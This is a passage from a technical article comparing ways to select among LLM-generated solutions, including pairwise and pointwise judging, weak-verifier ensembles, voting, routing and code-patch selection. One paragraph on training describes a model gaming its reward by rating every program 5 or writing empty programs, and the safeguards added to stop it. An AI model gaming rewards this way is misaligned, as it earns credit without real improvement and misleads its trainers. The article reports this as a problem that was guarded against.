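The weights also put A above B, although B won two comparisons and A won only one, because B's wins were narrow and its loss was by five points. Weighting helps only if large rating differences reflect better evidence. A confident error about one pair can do more damage than it could if every win counted equally.

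With four candidates, three rounds cover all six pairs, so the procedure saves no comparisons. With 16 candidates, the largest budget that Singh and colleagues tested was 48 of the 120 possible comparisons. Their smallest was 16, one per candidate. Giving each candidate two opponents uses all 16, which leaves none for comparing close rivals.

### What the V1 experiments found

Singh and colleagues had each model judge its own solutions, using the same 1–10 scale for both kinds of judging. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

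| Test and model | Candidates | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| CodeContests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16 | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 28.3 | 33.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B solved 12 more of the 165 programming problems in CodeContests with pairwise judging. By McNemar's test, that gain would be significant only if the two kinds of judging gave different results on about 30 problems or fewer, and the paper doesn't report that number. Pairwise judging also did better on other programming sets and on competition mathematics, which strengthens the overall evidence.

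SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The judge read the report and the proposed code changes but couldn't run anything. Always taking the first candidate solved 26.3%, so pointwise judging added only 2 percentage points. Ties may explain the small gain. In the paper's five printed examples, the pointwise rankings list most of the candidates in the order the model wrote them, as would happen if most had tied and the software had ranked the earlier one first.

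Selection helped most on hard problems. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, a single GPT-OSS-20B solution was right 40.2% of the time, and choosing among 16 solutions by pairwise comparison raised this to 63.9%. On the easy problems, single solutions were already right 99.3% of the time.

Pairwise judging used up to three times as many judging calls as pointwise judging, which could account for some of the gain. In a fairer comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was limited to 64 calls for writing and judging combined. It averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with pointwise judging and 45% with pairwise judging. This comparison still favours pairwise judging somewhat, since each pairwise call includes two solutions.

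Comparing solutions in pairs mattered more than choosing the pairs carefully. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy was 72.5% with random pairs and 76.3% with the full procedure, a difference of five problems. A builder could reasonably start with random pairs, which are much simpler to program.

Singh and colleagues also compared selection with repeated merging. As merging went on, fewer problems had at least one correct answer among the 16 solutions, because the model sometimes discarded a correct solution or introduced errors into it. Selection reached higher accuracy with 48 judging calls than merging did at any point in ten rounds.

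### Training one model to solve and compare

The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct simultaneously to write programs and to compare them. The model earned rewards for programs that passed the tests and for ratings close to the truth. Two safeguards stopped it from earning rewards without improving. Ratings near the middle of the scale earned nothing, because otherwise the model learned to give every program a 5. The comparisons always included at least one correct program, because otherwise the model could write empty programs and earn rewards for rating them as wrong.

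When each model chose among 16 programs it had written, the one trained to compare pairs scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher than the one trained to score programs separately. Learning to compare also helped the model solve problems, as its single programs scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than after ordinary training.

### When pairwise judging does worse

A method that produces fewer ties doesn't necessarily pick better responses. Gondara and colleagues checked how often each judge's top response was also GPT-4's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched GPT-4 60.7% of the time when it scored responses from 0 to 100, and 54.4% of the time when it compared every pair. The other two judges also matched GPT-4 less often when they compared pairs.

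Position bias was at least part of the cause. The system compared each pair only once and always put the response listed earlier first. On prompts with four responses, Nemotron picked the first-listed response 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, when 25% would show no bias. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a remedy that needs fewer comparisons than running every pair in both orders. This method arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in each position.

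The judges in that study also had to answer immediately, while Singh and colleagues' judges reasoned first. Gondara and colleagues compared general responses and used another model's ratings as the standard, while Singh and colleagues used problems whose answers a program can check. This difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Landesberg also used general responses and model ratings, and found that with two candidates, comparing them directly recovered far more of the possible gain than scoring them separately. Still, the case for pairwise judging looks strongest when one candidate is objectively right and the judge can reason before answering.

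Even then, a comparison can reward the wrong quality. For one bug in the Django web framework, pointwise judging chose the correct candidate, a short change to one file. Pairwise judging chose a longer change to two files, which looked more thorough but broke something else.

Guan and Du tried to make comparisons more reliable by using several prompts, each of which compares two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness. The majority decides which solution advances in a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, this method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task when compared with voting, a trained scoring model, and using the same kinds of prompts to approve or reject each solution separately. A tournament with one general prompt and the same number of calls also did worse, so separating the aspects seems to help.

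A judging prompt can also allow ties between candidates. Guan and Du let the judge state no preference, since forcing a choice between two equally wrong solutions adds noise. In *You're Hired*, by contrast, the interviewer reread up to ten candidates together and had to give them different scores unless they were truly indistinguishable. That removes ties, but some of the new score differences may be arbitrary.

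### Why a larger set is harder to choose from

*Pass@N* is the share of problems for which at least one of *N* sampled solutions is correct, so it is the highest accuracy that selection could achieve. It rises as *N* grows, but so does the number of wrong solutions, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose each solution to a certain type of problem has a 10% chance of being right. A pointwise judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. On a pair with one right and one wrong solution, its selection accuracy is (90 + 80)/2 = 85%. The system picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all of them if the judge accepts none. If errors are independent, the results are as follows.

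| Candidates | Pass@N | Accuracy after selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 3 points |
| 4 | 34% | 24% | 10 points |
| 8 | 57% | 31% | 26 points |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 65 points |

With 40 candidates, the judge accepts about four right solutions and seven wrong ones, so a random pick among them is right about a third of the time. Raising accuracy above that level requires a better judge, because more candidates add right and wrong solutions to the accepted group in the same proportion.

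A knockout tournament has a similar problem. If only one of eight candidates is right, that candidate must win three comparisons in a row. With a selection accuracy of 85%, its chance of winning the tournament is 0.85³, or 61%.

The last column of the table is the *generation-verification gap*. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as Pass@K minus the system's accuracy, where *K* is the number of candidates. With two base methods, the gap is the headroom that the selector fails to capture. If the selector does worse than the stronger method, the gap is all of the headroom plus the accuracy lost.

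### Combining many weak judges

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to close the gap with Weaver, which combines 33 open models that judge or score responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap to Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
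| Self-verification | 66.9% | 25.0 points |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |
| Perfect selection (Pass@100) | 91.9% | 0 points |

The paper's scores for self-verification on the four sets average 68.2%, so the 66.9% average it reports is probably a mistake. By either figure, self-verification did no better than taking the first response, although a correct response was nearly always available.

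Weaver turns each judge's score into a vote for or against a response, drops the least useful judges and gives the more accurate ones more weight. It estimates their accuracy from how often they agree, mostly without an answer key. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are equally accurate on right and wrong responses. If their accuracies are *p*, *q* and *s*, the first two agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and each judge is right more than half the time, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many responses are correct overall.

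The method depends on the judges making independent errors. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, they agree often and both look more accurate than they are. Real judges' errors can be far from independent, as Kohli's panel of nine judges shows.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect responses and fitting Weaver separately to each group. A working system couldn't calculate that ratio without an answer key. It is unclear from the main text whether the 87.7% depends on this step, so a builder shouldn't expect the same result without testing.

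### Finding the best candidate or just a better one

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They copied an agent's work and planted one flaw in each copy, such as an invented citation. A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best of 14 models succeeded on 45.7% of pairs for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report.

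Those results look worse than a coin toss partly because a tie counted as a failure. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning flaws, which is hard to explain unless it gave both records in nearly every pair the same score. Breaking those ties at random would have got about half of the pairs right, so the low figures are partly another case of saturation. Judging the altered step instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's success on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%.

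Success fell further when the judge had to score the original above all of four to seven flawed copies at once, especially for long records of an agent's steps. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because a judge that ranked the original above any one copy 80% of the time would rank it above all of five copies only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. Accuracy measured on pairs therefore overstates how well a judge will do with a larger set.

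Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two small models answered 400 open-ended questions in medicine and science, and a judge picked one response from each set of candidates. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40.

The two studies mostly measure different things. *Time to REFLECT* counts a judge as right only if it finds the single best candidate. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit, so picking the third-best of 40 responses could still be a large improvement over a random one. The choice of measure also matters in the invented example above. Going from 4 to 40 candidates raises accuracy from 24% to 33%, but it also widens the gap to perfect selection from 10 points to 65. A builder who sees only the rise in accuracy may not notice how many correct candidates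 the selector passes over.

The results conflict on how long the gains continue as candidates are added. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, simpler selection methods stopped improving after a few candidates, while Zhang and colleagues' judges were still improving at 40. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues gave the judges the same marking criteria for each question that the final grader used. Selectors don't ordinarily have these criteria, so the 17.2 points measure what selection can achieve with them.

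### Counting the calls

The next table gives the number of judging calls for each procedure, on top of the *N* calls that write the candidates.

| Procedure | Judging calls | With 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 |
| All candidates in one prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Knockout, one order | *N* − 1 | 15 |
| Pointwise, one score each | *N* | 16 |
| V1 | *N* to 3*N* | 16 to 48 |
| Ring, then two leading candidates against the rest | up to *N* + 2(*N* − 2) | 44 |
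| Every pair, one order | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 120 |
| Knockout, both orders, five aspects | 10(*N* − 1) | 150 |
| Weaver with all 33 judges | 33*N* | 528 |

The ring procedure comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. The system first compares neighbours in the ring, then compares the leaders with all the other candidates. With three leaders and 20 candidates per task, it solved 66.17% of a set of command-line tasks, more than V1's best result in the same test. It also replaces whole-number ratings with an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so some of the advantage may come from finer scores.

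Published counts of compared pairs can greatly understate the computation required. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the ring procedure with three criteria and four evaluations per criterion, or 12 evaluations for each pair. With 16 candidates, comparing 44 pairs would take 528 evaluations. Pairwise calls are also longer, because each one includes two solutions. For Weaver, a small model trained to imitate its verdicts kept about 98% of its accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for judging.

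The easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to remove duplicates. The system in *Mid-Harness* (2026), which chooses between an agent's possible next actions, skips judging if all the valid candidates are the same. For problems with a final answer, a system can group the candidates by answer and compare one solution from each group. Sixteen solutions with three different answers then need 3 comparisons instead of 120. However, if the solution chosen from a group is badly written, it may make a correct answer look wrong.

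It's also possible to compare candidates without any judging calls. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, used the confidence that a model had in each solution while writing it, which the token probabilities provide. For each pair of answers, they counted how often solutions with one answer had higher confidence than solutions with the other. They then adjusted the vote:

log(new score) = log(votes) + comparative advantage,

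where the advantage runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that one answer has 5 votes and another has 3, but the second has an advantage of 0.5 and the first −0.5. The new scores are 5 × e^−0.5 = 3.0 and 3 × e^0.5 = 4.9, so the second answer wins. With two answers, the adjustment can overturn a lead of at most e², or about 7 votes to 1. Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised accuracy by about 2% on average over voting alone.

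## Which methods to combine, and when to vote or route instead

The choice of base methods determines how many damage and rescue questions there are, which sets both the headroom and the break-even accuracy. It also affects selection accuracy, because some pairs of solutions are easier to tell apart than others. Changing one of the methods can help more than improving the selector, and sometimes a vote or a router works well enough and costs less.

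### Similar and different methods

To test similar methods on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues replaced the program with a second solution in words. For ChatGPT, the second solution came from the same method at temperature 0.1 instead of 0. For GPT-4, it came from a prompt with more complex exemplars.

| Candidates | Headroom | Selection accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, words and program | 8.6 points | 60.4% | +1.8 |
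| ChatGPT, words at two temperatures | 7.5 points | 52.2% | 0 |
| GPT-4, words and program | 2.5 points | 72.6% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4, words with two sets of exemplars | 1.7 points | 58.8% | +0.1 |

When ChatGPT chose between its two solutions in words, the problem was poor selection more than a lack of room for improvement. At least 15% of the questions were discordant for that pair, and ChatGPT would have scored at least 1.2 points higher if it had picked correctly on 60.4% of them.

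The opposite problem arises when the methods differ a lot in accuracy. In another test, Codex wrote the programs, while ChatGPT wrote the solutions in words and made the choice. Selection accuracy rose to 70.6%, but the gain fell to 0.4 points. Codex's programs were 9.3 points less accurate than ChatGPT's solutions in words, so selection had to be about 70% accurate to break even. Always picking the solution in words would also have given a selection accuracy of about 70%, so the rise may reflect only ChatGPT's preference for words. When GPT-4 chose between the same candidates, the gain was 3.6 points and the score was 84.4%, but GPT-4 scored 94.6% when it solved the problems itself.

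### Ali's law of rescue and damage

Ali studied how to predict whether a second model will help. The study combines two models' answers by weighted vote, and no model reads the solutions. Each model answers a question 24 times. For each option, the vote takes the share of the less accurate model's answers, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the other model's share. The option with the highest total wins.

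Let *a* and *b* again be the shares of damage and rescue questions, judged by each model's own most common answer. Let *c* and *z* be the shares that both models get right and wrong. Then

gain = *αb* − *γa* + *βz* − *κc*,

where *α* is the share of rescue questions that the vote gets right and *γ* is the share of damage questions that it gets wrong. These two terms also describe a selector's gain.

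The other two terms cover cases where a vote changes the result even though both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose the first model gives options A, B and C 10, 9 and 5 votes, and the second gives them 5, 9 and 10. B is neither model's favourite, but it wins an equally weighted vote with 18 votes to 15 each for A and C. If B is correct, voting gives the right answer, which no selector could have done by choosing between the two favourites. The term *βz* counts such cases, and *κc* counts those where both models are right but the vote is wrong. In Ali's data, both terms averaged less than 0.12 points.

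If we ignore those terms and use the *accuracy-gap identity*, *a* = *b* + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the models' accuracies, the formula becomes

gain ≈ (*α* − *γ*)*b* − *γ*Δ.

The gap reduces the gain, as it did for a selector. The gain is positive only if *α*/*γ* is greater than *a*/*b*. For a given share of rescue questions, a wider gap therefore requires the rate of converting rescue questions to exceed the rate of losing damage questions by a larger factor.

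### The ceiling on any selector

No selector can gain more than *b*, the headroom. If the stronger model has accuracy *p* and the weaker one *q*, then *b* can't exceed 1 − *p*, because a rescue question is one that the stronger model gets wrong. It also can't exceed *q*, because the weaker model has to get it right. With *m* as the average of the two accuracies, the smaller of these limits is

min(*m*, 1 − *m*) − Δ/2.

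For a given average accuracy, each extra point of gap between the two methods' accuracies lowers the ceiling on headroom by half a point. The ceiling also applies to a model that reads the solutions, since it can return only one of the two answers. The actual headroom is often well below the ceiling. Accuracies of 80% and 78% give a ceiling of 20 points, while the headroom in the earlier invented test was 8.

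The actual headroom depends on how much the two models' successes overlap, which an ordinary correlation measures poorly. Suppose one model solves 90% of the questions and the other solves 50%, all of them among the first model's 90%. The second model solves nothing the first model misses, yet the correlation between their results is only 0.33, the highest value their different accuracies allow.

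Ali therefore divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. The result is the *accuracy-adjusted correlation*, *φ*adj, which is 1 in this example. It is tied to the headroom by

*b* = *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *φ*adj).

The product *q*(1 − *p*) is the share of rescue questions we would expect if the models' successes were independent. An adjusted correlation of 0.5 means the actual share is half that. On the 2023 GSM8K results, the formula gives 0.43 for ChatGPT's words and programs and about 0.5 for its two sets of solutions in words. For GPT-4, it gives 0.51 for words and programs and 0.63 for the two sets of exemplars. The similar pairs overlapped more, but for ChatGPT the difference was small.

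### How well the law predicted gains

The test used ten open-weight models with 20 to 31 billion parameters, which can be paired in 45 ways. The models answered 3,000 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. They also worked on 98 questions from digital forensics challenges, using tools to examine disk images and network traffic.

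When the weaker model had 40% of the vote on SuperGPQA, voting got 33.8% of rescue questions right and 16.5% of damage questions wrong. At those rates, a pair of models gains from voting only if it has fewer than about twice as many damage questions as rescue questions. Ali then used the two rates to predict the gain for every pair on all three benchmarks.

For example, Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B had accuracies of 47.4% and 46.7% and an adjusted correlation of 0.51. The rescue share was therefore 0.467 × 0.526 × 0.49, or 12.0%. The predicted gain was 0.173 × 12.0 − 0.165 × 0.7, or about 2 points, and the actual gain was 2.7 points.

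The table shows how well several measures ranked the 45 pairs by their actual gains. A value of 1 or −1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance.

| Measure | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Share of rescue questions | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy gap | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Adjusted correlation | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
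| Ordinary correlation | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The share of rescue questions alone did better than the full prediction on both multiple-choice benchmarks, but worse on forensics, where the models differed widely in accuracy and damage mattered more. The full prediction is the safer choice on a new task, but only for ranking pairs, because on GPQA Diamond its errors were slightly larger than those from predicting no gain for every pair.

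The paper also reports that *αb* − *γa* explains at least 96% of the variation in gains when both rates are measured separately for each pair. This confirms that the two missing terms are small. Rates measured this way can't be used to predict gains, because measuring them requires the results of the vote.

Most pairs did not gain at the 40% weighting. Of the 45 pairs, 20 gained on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and 7 on forensics, where the average pair lost 3.5 points. For 35 of the forensics pairs, no weight that Ali tried produced a gain. A pair with a large gain can still score lower than a single model outside the pair. Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B had the largest gain on SuperGPQA at this weighting, but their combined score was about 50%, far below the 69.0% that Gemma-4-31B reached alone.

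The prediction is most useful when a builder has only one answer per question from each model, as in an ordinary benchmark run. In that case, its ranking of the SuperGPQA pairs had a correlation of 0.73 with their true gains. With two answers per question, trying the vote ranked the pairs better, with a correlation of 0.90.

The headroom, the ceiling and the adjusted correlation are the same for a selector, but the rates of 33.8% and 16.5% describe a weighted vote, and a model that reads the solutions may do much better or worse. The 45 pairs all come from the same ten models, so the study tests whether the law holds for new tasks but not whether it holds for new models.

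### Voting

Selection and voting can work together. Zhao and colleagues ran their procedure several times on each question, with solutions that varied between runs, and took a majority vote over the selected answers. The table compares this with a vote over ChatGPT's solutions in words on GSM8K, and gives the cost of running the full test set at 2023 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
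| Vote over 15 solutions in words | 87.4% | $34 |
| Vote over 5 selected answers | 88.2% | $29 |
| Vote over 40 solutions in words | 88.3% | $90 |
| Vote over 15 selected answers | 89.2% | $88 |
| Vote over 80 solutions in words | 88.2% | $180 |
| Vote over 20 selected answers | 89.5% | $117 |

(The paper's table labels the last row as 15 samples, but its text gives 20, and the cost is four times that of 5.)

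Five selected answers matched the accuracy of 80 votes at about a sixth of the cost. That comparison overstates selection's advantage, because voting had stopped improving by 40 samples and the rest only added cost. At similar cost, selection was ahead by 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points (about 11 or 12 questions). GPT-4 gained a similar amount, scoring 96.8% with 15 selected answers and 95.8% with 15 votes over solutions written in words.

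The experiment also doesn't compare the selector with a vote that mixes both methods. The selector chooses between a solution in words and a program, so its answers draw on two methods, while the plain vote draws on one. A vote over five solutions in words and five programs would have cost about $25 and needed no selector. Without that result, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the selector and how much from mixing methods.

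Newer results also favour selection when the selector is good. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had models criticise candidates and compare them in pairs. On the harder problems in the MATH benchmark, a single solution was right 48.8% of the time and the selected one 71.2%. At least one candidate was right on 75.0% of the problems. The selector clearly beat a majority vote on these problems and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school maths problems. But a poor selector can do worse than a vote, as self-verification did in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

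### Routing

A router chooses a method before any solution exists. *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods with four models on ten benchmarks. One method answers directly and another reasons step by step. The other four can search the web and run code. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool use, Plan-Execute makes a plan first, Reflection criticises and revises its answer, and ReCode uses programs to solve the task.

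The best method depended on the task. With GPT-5, ReAct raised accuracy from 28% to 72% on GAIA, whose questions often require web searches. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 85% to 70% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

The router converts the question's text into a list of numbers, adds simple features such as the question's length, and uses a small statistical model to pick a method. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate router for each language model on 70% of the tasks and tested it on the other 229. The table shows average accuracy over the four language models.

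| Choice of method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 47.6% |
| Best fixed method for each model | 50.3% |
| Trained router | 53.1% |
| Perfect choice for each task | 68.9% |

The router gained 2.8 of the 18.6 points available over the best fixed method, or 15%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is for Gemini 3 Flash alone, using the router version that did best for that model. The paper also measures the router's gain relative to direct answers, which are an easier baseline for some of the other models. For GPT-5, the router achieved 31% of the possible gain over direct answers but only 17% over ReAct.

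Probably no router could close all of the remaining gap. With six attempts at a multiple-choice question, one may be right by luck, and a router can't predict which one from the question's wording.

Asking the language model to pick a method did not work well. Qwen3-Max scored 42.4% when it picked the method and 49.8% when it always answered directly. The paper reports GPT-5's score with its own picks as 67.1% in the text and 60.3% in the results table. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the text also says that GPT-5's picks did worse than the trained router, which scored 64.2%.

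Routing uses far fewer tokens than selection, though. For GPT-5, the router used about twice as many tokens as direct answers. Running all six methods for a selector to choose among would use about 25 times as many, not counting the selector's own tokens.

### Four questions, six methods

Zhou and colleagues print GPT-5's answers to four questions, and these show when a vote works.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Result of a vote |
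|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's role in a Polish television series | Wojciech (3) | Andrzej, Bartek, Piotr (1 each) | Right |
| Second-largest rice producer in 2023 | China (2) | India (4) | Wrong |
| Which statistical error is worse in two workplaces | C (3) | D (3) | Tied |
| A product of dimensions in knot theory | None | 362,880 (6) | Wrong |

On the first question, the methods that failed guessed different names, so three matching answers were enough to win the vote. On the second, GPT-5 seems to have memorised India as the answer, and four methods repeated it. One of them, Reflection, did so even after using its tools ten times. A router could have got this question right by detecting that it needed a search and sending it to ReAct. A selector could also have got it right by comparing the evidence in the solutions, although one that had memorised the same wrong answer might have chosen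 India too.

On the last question, all six methods made the same wrong conjecture and answered 362,880. A system that calls its selector only when answers differ would have returned that answer without checking it.

### Selecting among code patches

In software repair, a system can run the candidates, which gives it more evidence for choosing between them. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Each candidate is a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, and it counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Papers on this task call Pass@N *coverage*.

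In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten patches for each bug, each with its own test script. Their system runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts. The model then writes new tests to tell those three apart, sees the results and chooses one. The researchers also used this last step to choose among the final patches of five repair systems. The next table compares their results with those of Sunkaraneni and colleagues. Its last column gives the share of the possible gain over the baseline that the selector achieved.

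| Candidates | Baseline | Selected | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patches from one system (Ehrlich and colleagues) | 45.8% (random patch) | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| 5 patches from five systems (Ehrlich and colleagues) | 62.8% (best system) | 66.2% | 80.8% | 19% |
| 8 patches from GPT-5.4 nano (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0% (one attempt) | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

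Five different systems had the highest coverage, but selection recovered the smallest share of the possible gain. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that different methods are easier to choose between. One reason may be that each system had already picked its own best patch, so the remaining wrong patches were plausible. The researchers also skipped the first round of tests because there were only five candidates. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which was the best of the five systems and so harder to beat than a random patch. Measured from a random patch, the share is 27%.

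The GPT-5.4 nano result shows that one model can supply enough variety by itself. Eight attempts raised coverage by 12 points, and the selector converted most of that gain into correct patches. Combining attempts by one method can therefore work, even though it failed with ChatGPT's two similar solutions in 2023.

Some papers report the selected score as a share of coverage, which makes selectors look better than they are because it gives credit for tasks that almost any choice would have solved. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports a selector that solved 376 of the 408 tasks (92%) for which at least one of eight patches was correct. The selector on the five systems' patches reached 82% by this measure but captured only 19% of the possible gain over the best system.

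### What helps a selector choose a patch

Tests help most when they narrow the candidates before the model chooses. When Ehrlich and colleagues had the model choose directly among all ten patches, it did worse than taking the patch that passed the most tests. When tests first narrowed the set to three, the model did better than the tests alone. The whole selection stage accounted for about 6% of the system's costs. *Kozuchi Agent* relies on tests more heavily, running a test suite about 44 times per task on average.

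Access to the surrounding code also helps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, with coverage of 79.2%, and changed only what the selector could read. Giving it the project's files raised the score from 67.0% to 69.6% and the share of the possible gain it captured from 24% to 40%, but each judgement took much longer.

Repeating the comparisons helped less. For the GPT-5.4 nano patches, one comparison per pair reached 75.5% at $0.97 per task, three reached 76.2% at $1.10, and further comparisons added little. The researchers prove that repetition can make a weak judge reliable, but the proof assumes that the judge is right more than half the time on every pair of a good and a bad candidate. Repetition makes the choice worse on any pair where the judge tends to prefer the wrong patch. For example, a majority of 11 independent comparisons is right about 75%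 of the time if the judge is right 60% of the time on that pair, but only about 25% of the time if the judge is right 40% of the time.

In the same paper, eight attempts by the small model plus selection did about as well as one attempt by a better model, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on, and cost about the same. Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of the tasks at $1.05 each, according to outside figures.

### Voting on patches

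Two patches can make the same repair but be written differently, so voting requires a rule for which patches count as the same. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes systems that group patches by code structure, similarity of meaning or the tests they pass.

A vote still fails when the most common repair is wrong. *EGSS* (2026) warns that several attempts can converge on the same plausible but incorrect fix, which Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) call the "popularity trap" in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*. The ten small and medium-sized models they tested could together solve up to 83% more problems than the best one alone. Methods that favoured the most typical candidates fell into the trap, while one that favoured variety kept up to 95% of the combined potential. But that method keeps several candidates for each problem,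 so a user who needs one program still has to choose among them.

More candidates can lower the score. ByteDance, which develops the coding agent Trae, found that an earlier selection method did worse with eight or nine patches than with three or four. It then added a step that uses tests to remove bad patches before selection.

### When every candidate is wrong

With a good selector, the system fails mainly because none of the candidates is correct. For the GPT-5.4 nano patches, 89% of the tasks that the system failed had no correct patch among the eight. Going from 8 to 16 patches raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

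Merging can solve such problems, but Farmanfarmaian's small model solved them more often by starting from scratch. If a system's failures are mostly of this kind, its builder should first try a new base method or a stronger model, and adopt merging only after comparing it with a fresh attempt.

### Deciding with a labelled sample

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder has 400 labelled questions and two base methods, words and programs.

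1. **Count the outcomes.** Both methods are right on 268 questions and both are wrong on 52. Only words are right on 44, and only programs on 36. Words score 312, or 78%, and programs score 304, or 76%. So *a* is 11%, *b* is 9%, and the headroom is 9 points.
2. **Calculate break-even.** It is 44/80, or 55%. The methods are close in accuracy and often fail on different questions, so a selector is worth testing.
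3. **Measure the selector.** It picks correctly on 35 of the 44 damage questions and 23 of the 36 rescue questions. Its selection accuracy is 58/80, or 72.5%. It fixes 23 questions and breaks 9, a net gain of 14, so it scores 326, or 81.5%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02.
4. **Test the alternatives on the same questions.** The results are in the table below. The answers differ on 120 of the 400 questions, so the selector adds 0.3 calls per question.

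| System | Correct | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 312 | 78.0% | 1 |
| Trained router | 314 | 78.5% | 1 |
| Vote over three solutions in words | 320 | 80.0% | 3 |
| Selector | 326 | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| Perfect selector | 348 | 87.0% | – |

The selector is the best choice here, though its lead of six questions over the vote could easily be due to chance. It makes fewer calls, but they are longer, so the builder should compare the actual costs. If the costs are similar, it would be worth testing both methods on a larger sample before committing to either.

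The selector still fails on 74 questions. It chose wrongly on 22 of them, and neither method solved the other 52. Better selection could therefore add at most 5.5 points.

Now suppose the builder tests the same system on 400 questions of a different kind. Only words are right on 60 of them, and only programs on 12. Break-even rises to 60/72, or 83%. If the selector is as accurate as before on each group, it will pick correctly on about 55 of the 72, or 77%. It will fix about 8 questions and break about 12, so the builder should use words alone.

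Even a perfect selector would gain only 3 points on these questions. A better way of writing programs could help more. Solving a words-only question with a program would remove a damage question, and solving a question that both methods had failed would add a rescue question.
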